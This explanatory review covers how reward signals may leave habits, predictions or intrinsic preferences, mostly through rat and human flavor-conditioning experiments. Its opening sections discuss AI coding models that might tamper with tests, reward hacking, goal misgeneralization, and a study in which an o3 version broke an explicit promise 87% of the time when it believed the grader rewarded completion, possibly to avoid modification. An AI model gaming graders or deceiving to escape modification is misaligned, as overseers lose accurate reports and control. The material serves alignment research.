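# How Reward Signals Shape What Learned Agents Value for Its Own Sake

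## What would show that an agent values something for itself?

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program comes to act more often in ways that bring reward. Rewards come with other things. Food has a smell, wages come as coins, and a program that works produces a clean test report. The learner becomes attracted to some of these things. A person may want money only for what it buys, or may have come to want it for itself. In the second case money has intrinsic value for that person, meaning value apart from what they expect it to lead to. The same question arises about AI systems, because developers shape them with rewards and then release them into situations where the reward and the things that came with it may no longer occur together.

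A rat that has drunk sugar water flavored with a little almond will later drink mostly almond water when given a choice between plain water and unsweetened almond water. Boakes, Albertella and Harris ran experiments of this kind in *Expression of Flavor Preference Depends on Type of Test*, with control rats that got almond and sugar in separate sessions. The preference comes from pairing the flavor with the sugar. In *Flavor-flavor associations induce hedonic shifts in taste preference*, Fanselow and Birk (1982) gave rats almond and vanilla, one mixed with sweet saccharin and the other with bitter quinine. The rats later preferred the flavor that had been mixed with saccharin and avoided the one that had been mixed with quinine. Drinking different amounts of the flavors on their own produced no such shift.

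Developers can fine-tune a language model to write software, which means taking a model that has already learned from a great deal of text and training it further on this narrower task. In each round, the model writes a program, automatic tests run on it, and the results become a number. The training procedure uses that number to make the model's recent choices more or less likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects motives, works through a similar case in which the number is the count of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges the output. After many rounds, the programs pass the tests, but it is much less clear what the model is trying to achieve, if anything.

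The reward signal is the quantity that the learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behavior. For the model it is a number, and for the rat it is the bodily events that play the same part, such as sweetness on the tongue or sugar in the gut. A cue is a feature that accompanies reward in training, like the almond or the clean test report, although passing the tests produces the model's reward, while almond only accompanies the sugar. The policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions. Many learners also have a value function, which is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The sound takes on value because it predicts the cheese. "Value" in this sense is a forecast, so a high value for a cue doesn't yet show that the agent wants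 the cue for itself.

### Four things that training might leave behind

The rat's drinking could be a habit that the taste of almond triggers directly, without any expectation of sugar. The equivalent in a coding model would be a routine it runs whenever a prompt looks like a programming task, regardless of what the routine achieves.

The rat could also have learned that almond predicts sugar. In that case, it drinks because it expects sugar, and it would abandon almond for any cue that predicted sugar more reliably.

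Almond may instead have become valuable in itself. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explains the difference using a planning agent, which needs beliefs about where each action leads and a number for how desirable each outcome is. A fridge might get a zero and the chocolate bar inside it a ten, so the agent would open the fridge only to get the chocolate. An intrinsic preference for almond would mean that almond's own number has risen above zero.

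Finally, the agent may value the reward signal itself. De Font-Reaulx points out that the standard theory gives reward two roles, updating the learner and being what the learner aims at, but that a signal can shape an agent that never aims at it. A rat that aimed at the signal would leave its food for a button that set off the same bodily event directly. A coding model that aimed at it would want the high score, and would tamper with the tests if that raised its score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can therefore earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking.

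These can coexist in one agent, and an agent that seeks reward needs predictions to find it. But a rat that drinks almond-flavored liquid because it expects sugar may want the sugar without caring about the nerve signal it triggers.

These differences don't show during training. Every sip of almond brings sugar, so a rat with any of the four motives will drink and get the same reward. The learning process strengthens rewarded behavior, and here the behavior is identical. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues something that only coincided with the goal in training.

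The two motives produce the same behavior only while the cue and the reward stay together. If some of the coding tests contain mistakes, a model that wants correct programs will fail those tests and a model that wants the score will pass them, so training favors the second. If no such episodes occur in training, the difference doesn't appear until after release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, applies this to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model that has learned a set of narrow tricks will probably not invent bold new ones in unfamiliar situations, whereas a capable model that wants reward has a reason to do so.

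### Means that become ends

The idea of an intrinsic preference goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill argued that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. By long association, some come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. Mill thought that people likewise first value virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, but may come to love it for its own sake. He held that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to count such desires as parts of happiness, but the psychological claim can stand without that doctrine. He also distinguished desire from habit, writing that people may keep willing something out of habit after they no longer desire it.

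In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) gave the name "functional autonomy" to a motive that grows out of an earlier one and then continues without it. One of his examples is a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living, when the sea is only a "conditioned stimulus", or cue. Years later he is a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. Another is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport also cited rats that learned a task while hungry and often still performed it when full.

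The rats are the weakest of these examples, since habit would have the same effect. Habit is a less likely explanation for the sailor, because he now works in a bank, where there is no ship to trigger his old routine. But he may expect the sea to bring him something else, such as company or adventure, in which case he still values it as a means. The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practiced skills become motives, walking and dressing should be the strongest motives people have. Allport responded by limiting his claim to skills still being learned and to interests, such as science or art, that nobody completes.

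Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, restates this idea in terms of reinforcement learning. He tentatively defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which people received rewards, and suggests that people come to value those situations for their own sake. Experiments are needed to rule out habit or expectation in a given case, because neither his definition nor the older anecdotes can do so.

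### Tests that separate them

The oldest test is extinction, in which experimenters repeatedly present the cue without the reward and measure whether the response weakens. If a rat prefers a flavor only because it expects sugar, the preference should weaken when no sugar comes. Rats often keep a flavor preference through many such sessions, which makes the preference seem intrinsic, but the test is hard to interpret when the response may be a habit. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (González and de Brugada, 2026) notes that studies of lever pressing have found no guarantee that habits resist extinction. This is despite the fact that habits don't depend on expecting the reward, which could be a reason for them to persist without it.

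Devaluation makes the reward less desirable without changing the cue. In an early experiment by Adams, which the review *Investigating habits* describes, animals learned to press a lever for a reward. They then received the reward together with lithium chloride, which made them sick, and were returned to the lever. Animals with only moderate training now pressed less, so some expectation of the reward must have been motivating them. The final session offers no reward because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, new rewards would allow new learning, and the experimenter wants to know what the animal had already learned.

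González and de Brugada applied the method to flavors. Their 56 rats learned that one aroma came with sucrose and another with maltodextrin, a carbohydrate with the same calories. Half of the rats had three six-hour sessions with each mixture, and half had six. Each rat then drank up to 10 ml of one carbohydrate, which temporarily dulls the appeal of its taste. When the rats next chose between the two aromas in plain water, those with the shorter training drank less of the aroma that had been paired with the carbohydrate they had just drunk, while those with the longer training drank about the same amount of each.

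González and de Brugada suggest that a flexible preference had become a habit. That may be right, but an intrinsic liking for both aromas would give the same result. They also acknowledge that they never checked whether the sugar had lost its appeal for the long-trained rats. And long training does not reliably produce habits, since many devaluation studies have found that heavily practiced actions stay sensitive to the value of their outcome.

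Experimenters can rule out habit by testing whether an animal will learn a new action, because a habit only ties an old response to an old situation. *The amygdala*, a review of reward and fear learning, describes a procedure in which a tone precedes food, and the animal later finds a lever that produces only the tone. If the tone has become rewarding, the animal should learn to press the lever. But it might be pressing in the hope of food, so Parkinson and colleagues, in an experiment that Rigoli recounts, combined this test with devaluation. They taught rats that a visual cue preceded sugar water, then paired the sugar water with sickness. The rats still pressed a new lever to see the cue, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

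This argument has a gap, because a learner can predict reward in two ways. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes both. A model-based learner predicts the outcome and checks its current value, so spoiling the sugar lowers the cue's value at once. A model-free learner stores an estimate of the cue's value built up from past reward. Sickness after sugar doesn't change that estimate until the animal has experienced the cue followed by the bad outcome. A rat with an outdated estimate would therefore press the new lever, just as a rat that valued the cue for itself would. To tell the two apart, one has to let learning continue and see whether the pressing dies away, so extinction is needed after all.

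The most direct test makes the agent choose between the cue and the reward. Researchers can offer a rat almond in one bottle and sugar in the other, or put the coin at the left end of the level. If the rat chooses sugar, that proves little about whether it likes almond for itself, because it may like both and prefer sugar.

For language models, Højmark and colleagues created the conflict by changing beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, the preferences were reversed. (They avoided stating this in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.) Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety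 training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its beliefs about the grader therefore strongly affected its behavior, but this doesn't show that reward was its final aim. A model that tried to please the grader to protect some further goal, for instance to escape modification, would behave the same way, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both motives.

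The table gives the pure cases.

| What training left behind | Extinction | Devaluation | New action that earns only the cue | Cue against reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Response may weaken, perhaps slowly | No change | Agent does not learn it | Agent repeats the old response if the situation looks familiar |
| Prediction that the cue leads to reward | Response weakens as the forecast falls | Response drops at once if the agent looks ahead, later if it relies on a stored figure | Agent learns it while the forecast stays high | Agent takes the option with the higher forecast |
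| Intrinsic preference for the cue | Response lasts, since no forecast has failed | No change | Agent learns it and keeps it up | Agent takes the cue unless the reward outweighs it |
| Preference for the reward signal | Response stops once the agent notices that reward has ended | Agent turns to whatever still brings the signal | Agent learns it only if it seems to lead to reward | Agent takes the reward, by unfamiliar routes too |

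### What "removing the reward" can mean

Claims that a preference "persists without reward" are hard to compare, because the phrase covers four different changes.

Developers usually switch off a language model's learning when they release it, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed. A fixed policy keeps responding to the same situation in the same way whichever of the four products it contains, so the persistence of its behavior doesn't show which one that is. Rats, by contrast, keep learning through every test session, and some AI systems may come to do the same after release. In the discussion under *The behavioral selection model*, a reader asked what happens if they do. The reply was that selection then continues too, and that one has to specify the moment at which one wants to know the system's motives.

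Learning may instead continue with the reward set to zero, which is extinction in the strict sense. If the agent's behavior persists, that gives some evidence about whether the agent values what it pursues for its own sake. How much evidence depends on the learning rule, since some rules lower a reward prediction at every step where it proves too high, while others change nothing when all outcomes earn the same reward.

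Another test continues training with a different reward. The experimenter pairs the sugar with banana and leaves almond in plain water, or developers fine-tune the coding model to a new standard. The new reward works against the old preference, so if the preference survives, that is stronger evidence that it is intrinsic than surviving extinction would be. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because enough contrary training could presumably remove an intrinsic preference as well as a forecast of reward.

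In the remaining case, the reward loses its worth, as in devaluation, or the agent's beliefs about it change, as in the work of Højmark and colleagues, and nobody retrains the response. This case is the most informative of the four, provided that the agent has registered the change. Rigoli describes an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Half of them then ate their fill. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had only ever eaten that food while hungry, so they had not yet learned how little it was worth to them when full. Without knowing this, an observer could mistake their pressing for a habit or a fondness for the lever. When presses brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

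## How do animals and people come to prefer a flavor paired with food?

When a rat drinks almond-flavored sugar water, it tastes the sweetness, and soon afterwards its gut detects and absorbs the sugar. Either event could make the rat prefer the almond flavor. In flavor-flavor conditioning, an animal learns to prefer a flavor because it tasted the flavor together with something it already liked, usually sweetness. In flavor-nutrient conditioning, it learns to prefer a flavor because nutrients reached its gut after it swallowed. Ordinary sugar water can produce both kinds of learning at once, so experimenters who want to study one have to prevent the other.

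Myers (2018), in *The convergence of psychology and neurobiology in flavor-nutrient learning*, traces the distinction to two experiments that E. W. Holman published in 1975. In one, rats drank two flavors, such as almond and banana, one strongly sweetened with saccharin and the other less sweet. Saccharin has no calories, yet the rats later preferred the flavor that had been sweeter, even when it was no longer so sweet. In the other, rats drank a flavor and then, after a delay, either glucose or saccharin. They learned to prefer the flavor despite the delay, and the preference was stronger when glucose had followed it. Glucose is nutritious as well as sweet, so the nutrients probably made the difference. But the rats also tasted the glucose as they drank it, and they may simply have liked it better than saccharin.

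### Mixing a flavor with a liked taste

In the first experiment by Fanselow and Birk, ten rats could drink for only one hour a day, so they were thirsty. Five rats alternated daily between vanilla mixed with sweet saccharin and almond mixed with bitter quinine. The other five received the opposite combinations. After three days with each mixture, every rat could choose between vanilla and almond in plain water. On the first test day, vanilla made up 92% of what the first group drank and 15% of what the second group drank.

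The rats could have made this choice because the saccharin had made one flavor attractive, because the quinine had made the other unpleasant, or both. To separate these effects, Fanselow and Birk trained more rats, added a control group that drank all four substances separately, and tested each flavor against plain water. The control rats took 27% of their fluid from the almond bottle, compared with 70% for rats that had drunk almond with saccharin and 7% for those that had drunk it with quinine, so both tastes had an effect. The results for vanilla followed the same pattern, but the differences from the control group were not statistically reliable.

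The rats might instead have come to prefer whichever flavor they had drunk more of, since they drank about five times as much of the saccharin mixture as of the quinine mixture. In a third experiment, Fanselow and Birk fed each rat exactly 3.5 ml at a time from a syringe. Vanilla later made up 81% of the fluid drunk by rats that had received it with saccharin, compared with 41% for rats that had received it with quinine. The rats refused the quinine mixture after a few licks and the experimenter had to force the rest on them, which might have put them off the flavor. But forced feeding can't explain the first two experiments, where nobody forced the rats to drink, and unequal drinking can't explain the third. The remaining explanation is that the rats associated the two flavors they tasted together.

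### Sending nutrients straight to the stomach

Researchers can isolate the effect of nutrients by matching two solutions for taste and varying their calories. Warwick and Weingarten did this with rats in *Dissociation of palatability and calorie effects in learned flavor preferences*. Calories produced a flavor preference when the tastes were equally attractive, and taste produced one when the calories were equal. This method works only if the rats like both solutions equally. Delivering the nutrient through a tube into the stomach avoids this problem because the rat never tastes it.

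Garvin L. Holman, a different Holman from the one above, appears to have been the first to condition a flavor preference in this way. Sclafani (2016) discusses his paper, dated 1968 or 1969 depending on the reference, in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*. Hungry rats drank a flavored saccharin solution for five minutes, and Holman then pumped an eggnog diet into their stomachs. On alternate days they drank a different flavor, and he pumped in water instead. He then offered both flavors without any infusion. For the first 20 minutes, the rats took about 65% of their fluid from the flavor paired with eggnog, but the preference faded over the next two hours. Sclafani suggests that the short training sessions and the complex diet may explain the modest effect.

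Holman also asked whether food in the stomach could strengthen an action directly. His rats pressed a bar for stomach infusions when they felt or tasted something at the same time, such as the cold of a refrigerated diet passing through a tube in the nose and throat, or a little weak saccharin. Without such sensations, only a few learned to press, and they licked and gnawed the bar. When he used a retractable bar, which gave the rats little chance to lick it, they didn't press for food at all. He concluded that nutrients probably change the value of the accompanying sensations in the mouth rather than reinforcing pressing directly.

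More recent experiments have weakened that conclusion. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) describes mice that learned to press a lever for sugar infused into the stomach. Other mice learned to lick a dry spout for infusions of fat or glucose, although Sclafani points out that licking also stimulates the mouth. Pressing a lever involves the mouth less, so it is better evidence against Holman's conclusion, unless the mice chewed the lever as some of his rats did.

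For two decades after Holman's paper, infusions produced weak or unreliable flavor preferences. Elizalde reviewed this work in *Conditioned carbohydrate appetite in rats* (1990) and found that most successful experiments had produced preferences of only 60–75%. Other experiments had produced no preference or had taught the rats to avoid the flavor. She was working in Sclafani's laboratory, which obtained much stronger effects with a setup called the "electronic esophagus".

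Experimenters first surgically implant a thin tube in the rat's stomach. The rat then drinks cherry-flavored water from a spout, and a detector registers each lick. A computer uses the licks to control a pump, which sends a nutrient into the stomach as the rat drinks, in proportion to the amount. The nutrient is often Polycose, a brand of partly broken-down starch. On other days the rat drinks grape-flavored water and the pump delivers plain water. Finally, the experimenters offer cherry and grape side by side.

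Sclafani and Nissenbaum reported the first striking result from this method in *Robust conditioned flavor preference produced by intragastric starch infusions in rats* (1988). The flavors were available for 23 hours a day, and after four days of conditioning the rats took 96% of their fluid from the flavor paired with starch. The preference persisted through four days in which both flavors were paired only with water. According to a description of this line of work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, the usual preference is about 90%, after as few as two training sessions. Berthoud and colleagues give a range of 70–90% for rats and mice trained with glucose-based carbohydrates.

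Garvin Holman had presented his study as a test of an influential theory by the psychologist Clark Hull, in which rewards work by reducing a bodily need. Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats could eat ordinary chow whenever they wanted, so they had no obvious need for more starch, yet they learned a stronger preference than Holman's hungry rats. Sclafani concludes that restoring energy may contribute to the learning in hungry animals but is not essential. The two experiments can't show how much the delay mattered, because in the later one the starch arrived while the rats were drinking, but they also had far more time to drink and received a different nutrient.

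Sclafani's laboratory also produced preferences above 95% for sour or bitter flavors, which rats normally reject. Elizalde's rats were mildly averse to cherry- and grape-flavored water before training, but afterwards they preferred the starch-paired flavor to plain water.

These percentages measure the share of drinking that goes to one bottle, so rats that only slightly prefer a flavor could still choose it nearly every time. When Elizalde compared the trained flavor with saccharin and with the taste of Polycose, the learned preference was weaker than the rats' inborn liking for either. In that experiment, the rats didn't drink more of the trained flavor in total than they had before. They did drink more when the flavors were bitter or sour, although their facial reactions didn't show that the flavor had become more pleasant.

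### Which nutrients work, and how quickly

Myers gave rats one flavor in the first half of a meal and another in the second half, while glucose flowed into the stomach throughout. The rats came to prefer the first flavor, which suggests that they had detected the glucose within ten minutes of starting to drink. Animals usually associate a reward most strongly with the cue closest to it in time, so a slower response from the gut should have favored the second flavor.

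In a related experiment, Myers and colleagues swapped the bottle after the first few minutes. If only water had been entering the stomach, the rats drank about the same amount from the second bottle whatever its flavor. If glucose had been entering, they drank more when the flavor stayed the same and less when it changed. The rats seemed to connect the glucose with the first flavor before the meal ended. Myers leaves open whether this quick effect begins the lasting preference or is a separate process.

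In rats, fat takes longer than glucose to produce a reward signal. Rats preferred the flavor that came at the end of a fatty meal, and they needed more training with fat than with glucose with the same calories. So even when a pump delivers a nutrient as the rat licks, there is a further delay before the body produces the reward signal, and the delay is longer for some nutrients. Digestion does not seem to explain why fat is slower. Berthoud and colleagues note that fat has no effect until the gut has broken it down into fatty acids, but mice need to digest fat too, and they start drinking more within the first session. Myers suggests that the gut has several detection pathways, and that glucose stimulates more of them than fat does.

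The common name for all this, "flavor-calorie learning," is misleading. Fructose has as many calories as glucose, yet it conditions a much weaker preference in rats and none in one widely used strain of mice. The same mice learn to prefer a flavor paired with MDG, a modified form of glucose that the body absorbs but cannot use for energy. So the reward signal must come from detectors that respond to particular molecules. Their response usually indicates energy, but they can respond to a molecule that provides none and fail to respond to one that does.

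Energy may still play some part. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice had four sessions with one flavor and glucose and four with another flavor and MDG. Before training they had no marked preference, with 43% of their licks going to the flavor later paired with glucose. Afterwards they clearly preferred that flavor. The body's use of glucose may add a second signal to the one from the gut. Berthoud and colleagues also mention the possibility that MDG builds up in the body and has an unpleasant or inhibitory effect that partly cancels the learning.

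### How the signal reaches the brain

The first step is fairly well established for glucose. The protein SGLT1 carries glucose from the intestine into the cells of the gut lining, and mice without the SGLT1 gene do not learn to prefer a flavor paired with glucose. Some of these cells connect directly with the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem. When glucose enters them, they release a chemical messenger that makes the nerve fire. Signals from the brainstem then reach neurons that release dopamine, which the brain needs for many kinds of learning from reward.

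The role of the vagus nerve is less certain. In older experiments, animals still learned after surgeons cut it, so Myers thought in 2018 that a hormone or some other substance in the blood probably carried the signal. Newer methods can silence particular groups of nerve cells. Berthoud and colleagues report that silencing vagal neurons, or the brainstem neurons that respond to glucose, stopped mice from developing a preference for glucose over a calorie-free sweetener. They think the old surgery was too crude to settle the matter, since it may have left important fibers intact, and others may have grown back. But vagal activity can't be the whole explanation, because another sugar, galactose, stimulates the nerve about as much as glucose does and is much less effective at conditioning preferences.

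Dopamine seems necessary for forming a preference for a flavor paired with nutrients, but not for acting on it in a choice between two bottles. Rats given a drug during training that blocks one family of dopamine receptors, known as D1-like, later drink plenty of both flavors but do not prefer the one paired with nutrients. These rats also drink less during training, which might have given them less opportunity to learn, but undrugged rats limited to the same small amounts still learned strong preferences. Blocking dopamine after training leaves an existing preference in place.

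Researchers have also bypassed the gut by activating glucose-responsive brainstem neurons in mice through an artificial receptor they had added to those neurons. This made the mice switch from a sweet grape solution they had preferred to an unsweetened cherry one. An animal can therefore acquire a flavor preference from the neural signal that normally follows sugar, even when the flavor brings no sugar.

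### What happens in people

The human results are weaker and depend on what the experimenters measure. In *Differential hedonic, sensory and behavioral changes associated with flavor-nutrient and flavor-flavor learning*, Yeomans, Leitch and colleagues divided 60 people who liked sweet tastes into five groups. Before and after training, everyone tasted a sorbet with an unfamiliar flavor, rated it, and ate as much as they wanted. On four separate days in between, three of the groups consumed the flavor while hungry, each with a different ingredient: aspartame, which is sweet but adds almost no energy; maltodextrin, which provides energy with little taste; or sucrose, which is sweet and provides energy. The other two groups controlled for the effects of repeated tasting and testing.

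Only the sucrose group reported liking the flavor more than before, but both the sucrose and maltodextrin groups ate more of the sorbet. The aspartame and sucrose groups rated the sorbet as sweeter than before, although its recipe was the same. In the aspartame group, then, sweetness alone changed how the flavor tasted without making people like it more, a weaker result than Fanselow and Birk found in rats. With an average of only twelve people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small change in liking.

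*Flavor-nutrient learning independent of flavor-taste learning with college students* did find a change in liking. Capaldi and Privitera gave 24 students crackers with bitter cream cheese flavored with orange or banana. Students who had eaten the flavor in high-fat cheese later rated it as more pleasant in plain crackers than those who had eaten it in low-fat cheese. Since both cheeses were bitter, they attribute the difference to nutrients. But fat also changes how cheese feels in the mouth, and students might have liked the richer texture.

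Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, took great care to remove such clues. Researchers often use maltodextrin because it has so little taste, but in a preliminary test, 94% of the 18 volunteers could tell which yogurts contained it. Texture seemed to be the main clue, so the team added a flavorless thickener to the control yogurt. New volunteers then did no better than chance at telling the control from yogurt with the lowest concentration of maltodextrin, which was the concentration used in the main experiment.

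In the main experiment, 52 healthy volunteers ate one flavor of yogurt with maltodextrin on two days and another flavor with the thickener on two other days. The maltodextrin added about 100 kilocalories to a portion and the thickener fewer than two. After training, the maltodextrin flavor made up a larger share of the yogurt they ate than before, but their ratings of its pleasantness did not change. Earlier experiments with maltodextrin drinks had found small increases in liking at one dose but none at higher or lower doses. Some of those participants may have noticed the maltodextrin in their mouths, so part of the increase could have come from flavor-flavor conditioning.

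The change in eating came entirely from the 28 people who had initially eaten no more of the maltodextrin flavor than of the other. Chance probably doesn't explain this. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test, but unusually high ones tend to fall, and the other 24 people did not shift away from the maltodextrin flavor. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested people with obesity, people who had had weight-loss surgery, and a new group of healthy volunteers. Intake again shifted toward the maltodextrin flavor, pleasantness again did not, and the groups did not clearly differ. This time, however, the experimenters had deliberately paired maltodextrin with the flavor that each person ate less of at first. A chance shift is therefore harder to rule out, because no comparison group received maltodextrin with the initially favored flavor.

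Brain scans also suggest that the response to nutrients can be independent of how much people like a flavor. Myers cites an experiment in which people tasted a flavor previously paired with a carbohydrate. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area that receives dopamine signals, was related to how much their blood sugar had risen after the flavor during training, but not to how much they said they liked it.

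Differences in how people process sugar might help explain why results vary so much. *Metrics of glycemic control but not body weight influence flavor nutrient conditioning*, published in 2025, pooled data from two preliminary studies. Liking for the trained flavor increased less in people with higher fasting blood sugar or higher HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Body mass index did not predict the change. This is a correlation in preliminary data, and it concerns liking, which did not change in the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues. If it holds up, including many people with high blood sugar in a sample could hide an effect that exists in others.

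Reviewers agree that it is hard to condition flavor preferences in people by pairing flavors with nutrients. Berthoud and colleagues write that this works less readily in people than in rodents, especially in adults. Myers writes that successful laboratory demonstrations are relatively rare and notes several studies that found no effect. The difficulty of controlling what people eat is surely part of the reason, but he points out that it has not stopped progress in other research on human eating. One proposal is that modern diets weaken the learning, because the same flavor may come with many calories in one product and few in another. For flavor preferences, Myers finds little support for this explanation and some evidence against it. He also suggests that most Western adults have eaten such a variety of foods that experimenters can hardly offer them a new flavor. Cherry or grape is new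 to a laboratory rat that has eaten little besides chow.

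## Does the flavor preference last when the nutrient or sugar is taken away?

After experimenters take the sugar out of an almond drink or stop pumping a nutrient into the stomach, rats often keep choosing the flavor for weeks. But they may like it less than before, since a rat can keep choosing the same bottle over another even as it comes to like that bottle less.

### Weeks without the reward

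Elizalde ran two long extinction tests on rats that had learned, through the stomach-tube setup, to prefer either cherry or grape. In the first, she replaced the starch with water, so neither flavor brought any nutrients. The ten rats had been taking 98% of their fluid from the starch-paired flavor, and after eight days without starch they were taking 99% from it.

Ordinary food might have been maintaining the preference. Rats tend to drink with their meals, so they could have come to associate the flavor with the calories in their chow. For four days, Elizalde therefore let the rats eat only for two hours at midday and gave them the flavors two hours after removing the food. By the fourth day they were drinking 12 ml of the starch-paired flavor, down from 36 ml on the first, but it still made up 91% of what they drank from the two bottles. When they could eat freely again, its share rose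 to 95%.

Hunger explains some of the drop in drinking, since untrained rats on the same schedule cut their drinking by about two thirds on the first day. But the trained rats cut theirs gradually and did not return to their earlier level when the food came back. They had been drinking unusually large amounts of the flavor, perhaps because Elizalde had briefly sweetened it with saccharin in an earlier test. She concluded that this extra drinking had extinguished but the preference, measured by the rats' choices, had not.

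For the second test, Elizalde retrained seven of the rats and returned them to their home cages, where they had different bottles and no infusions. The starch-paired flavor fell from 94% to 78% of their intake within two days, then averaged about 75% over 38 days of choices. She suspects the early fall came from the change of cage and bottles, because the preference did not reliably weaken after that. The rats also drank little of the other flavor, so they had few chances to learn that the two now had the same effect. After 28 days, she offered them only that other flavor for two days. They drank it readily, but still preferred the starch-paired flavor when they had a choice again.

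These rats could change their preference when the rewards changed. About a month after the second test, the four rats that still had working stomach tubes took 70% of their fluid from the old favorite. Elizalde then reversed the pairings, so that the starch followed the other flavor. After two days with each flavor, the rats took 73% from the newly paired one, and after a second round of training they took 95%. Weeks without starch had not reversed the preference. One reason may be that a rat loses nothing by sticking with its favorite during extinction, because the other bottle brings no starch either.

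Preferences for flavors mixed with sugar can last as well. Harris, Shand and colleagues (2004) gave thirsty rats almond mixed with a weak sucrose solution, then offered them unsweetened almond water and plain water in 20 tests. The preference for almond stayed equally high throughout. In *A learned flavor preference persists despite the extinction of conditioned hedonic reactions*, Dwyer, Pincham and colleagues (2009) found that such a preference could outlast the signs of pleasure the flavor had come to produce.

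If rats get their food soon after each drinking session, almond may continue to predict food even without the sugar. Albertella and Boakes (2006), in *Persistence of conditioned flavor preferences is not due to inadvertent food reinforcement*, tested this by feeding rats immediately, 30 minutes or two hours after each extinction session. Neither extinction nor the delay before food had an effect in any of their four experiments, one with repeated choices between almond and water and three with almond alone. Two hours may not be long enough to stop the rats from connecting the almond with the food, since García Burgos (2011), in *Effectiveness of Nonreinforced Trials on Conditioned Flavour Preference Based on Nutrient*, cites evidence that rats can learn about nutrients that arrive one to five hours after a flavor. But the delay should still have made some difference if food had been maintaining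 the preference, because immediate feeding should maintain it better than delayed feeding.

Kimbrough and Houpt (2018), in *Forty-Eight Hour Conditioning Produces a Robust Long Lasting Flavor Preference in Rats*, found that a learned flavor preference was still there 48 days after training. The rats first had grape or cherry mixed with glucose and saccharin for 48 hours. For the next 14 days, they could choose between that flavor and the other one, both with saccharin but no glucose. The preference did not extinguish over those 14 days, and it remained when the rats faced the same choice again 34 days later. However, the 14 days of extinction removed the nutrient but not all of the sweetness. Rats that kept choosing their favorite flavor also kept tasting it with something sweet, so flavor-flavor conditioning could have renewed the preference.

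### A more sensitive comparison

The psychologist Andrew Delamater argued that these tests could easily miss a partial loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat divides its drinking between two bottles in proportion to their appeal. If almond has an appeal of 9 and water an appeal of 1, the rat takes 90% of its fluid from the almond bottle. If extinction lowers almond's appeal to 6, the rat still takes 86% from it, and an experimenter with ten rats could miss the difference. If the experimenter offers the weakened almond beside a banana flavor with an appeal of 9, the rat takes only 40% from the almond. Real rats may not follow this rule, but they can still choose a strongly preferred option over the alternative after it has lost much of its appeal.

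Delamater's solution was to train each rat with two flavors in the same way, extinguish only one, and then offer both. His group reported three such experiments in 2021. The rats were thirsty but had unlimited chow except while they were drinking.

In the first experiment, 32 rats drank two flavors mixed with sucrose ten times each and two others mixed with sucrose twice each. They then drank one flavor from each pair ten times in plain water. When the rats could choose within a pair, they drank more of the flavor they had never tasted without sugar, which made up 62% of their intake in the pair with ten sugared sessions per flavor and 59% in the pair with two. The difference between these figures was not statistically significant, although other conditioning experiments had suggested that stronger associations resist extinction better. The preference may already have reached full strength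 after two half-hour sessions.

A preference of about 60% suggests a modest loss. Under the proportional rule above, the extinguished flavor would still have two thirds of the other flavor's appeal. The 2021 experiments never offered the extinguished flavor against water, so they don't conflict with the earlier finding that rats still choose such a flavor over water.

An earlier experiment by Delamater makes it unlikely that the rats had just grown tired of a flavor they had drunk ten extra times. After he paired the sugar with sickness, rats preferred the extinguished flavor to the other one, which boredom would not explain.

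The other two experiments tested whether the loss was permanent. Extinguished responses often return after a rest, which is called spontaneous recovery. Psychologists take this as evidence that extinction hides the original learning without erasing it. In the second experiment, rats learned to like two flavors, and then the experimenters extinguished the preference for one of them. About three weeks later, they repeated the procedure with two new flavors and then tested both pairs. If the older extinguished preference had recovered, the rats should have drunk about equally from the two older flavors. Instead, the flavor that had never been extinguished made up 62% of what they drank from the older pair, compared with 59% for the recent pair.

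All four flavors had come with sucrose, so the rats might have treated the two extinguished flavors as alike, and recent experience with one could have affected their choices about the other. In the third experiment, Delamater's group made the pairs easier to tell apart by using sucrose for one and Polycose for the other. The rats again showed no sign of recovery, with figures of 57% for the older pair and 58.5% for the recent one.

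Some flavor learning can return after three weeks. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory paired one flavor with sucrose and another with Polycose, then switched the pairings. The experimenters later made one of the nutrients unattractive by pairing it with sickness. When they did this the day after the switched training ended, the rats avoided the flavor most recently paired with that nutrient. When they waited three weeks, the rats avoided the flavor first paired with it. The rats had therefore retained the original pairings even while they acted on the new ones.

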